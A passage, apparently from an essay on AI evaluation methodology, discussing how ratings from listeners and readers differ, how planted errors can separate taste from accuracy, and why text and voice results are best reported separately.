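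This fits Coyne's distinction between annotators who provide evidence about a question and annotators who have the authority to decide it for users. The first group should work under the conditions that make their evidence most accurate, and the second should experience what users will experience.

Trust and overall preference are harder to classify because they mix taste with judgements of accuracy. Planting errors in some answers can help separate the two. If listeners and readers disagree about pairs of accurate answers but are equally good at rejecting faulty ones, the difference is probably taste, and the developer should collect ratings in the channel people will use. If listeners choose faulty answers more often than readers do, mistakes are harder to notice in speech, and listeners' preferences should not count as evidence that an answer is sound.

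Developers should report text and voice results separately when people will use a model both ways, or when the developers don't yet know why the results differ. Averaging the results would lose useful information. For example, answer B to the wrestling prompt would average 67.5, which would make an entertaining story that ignored part of the request look mediocre.
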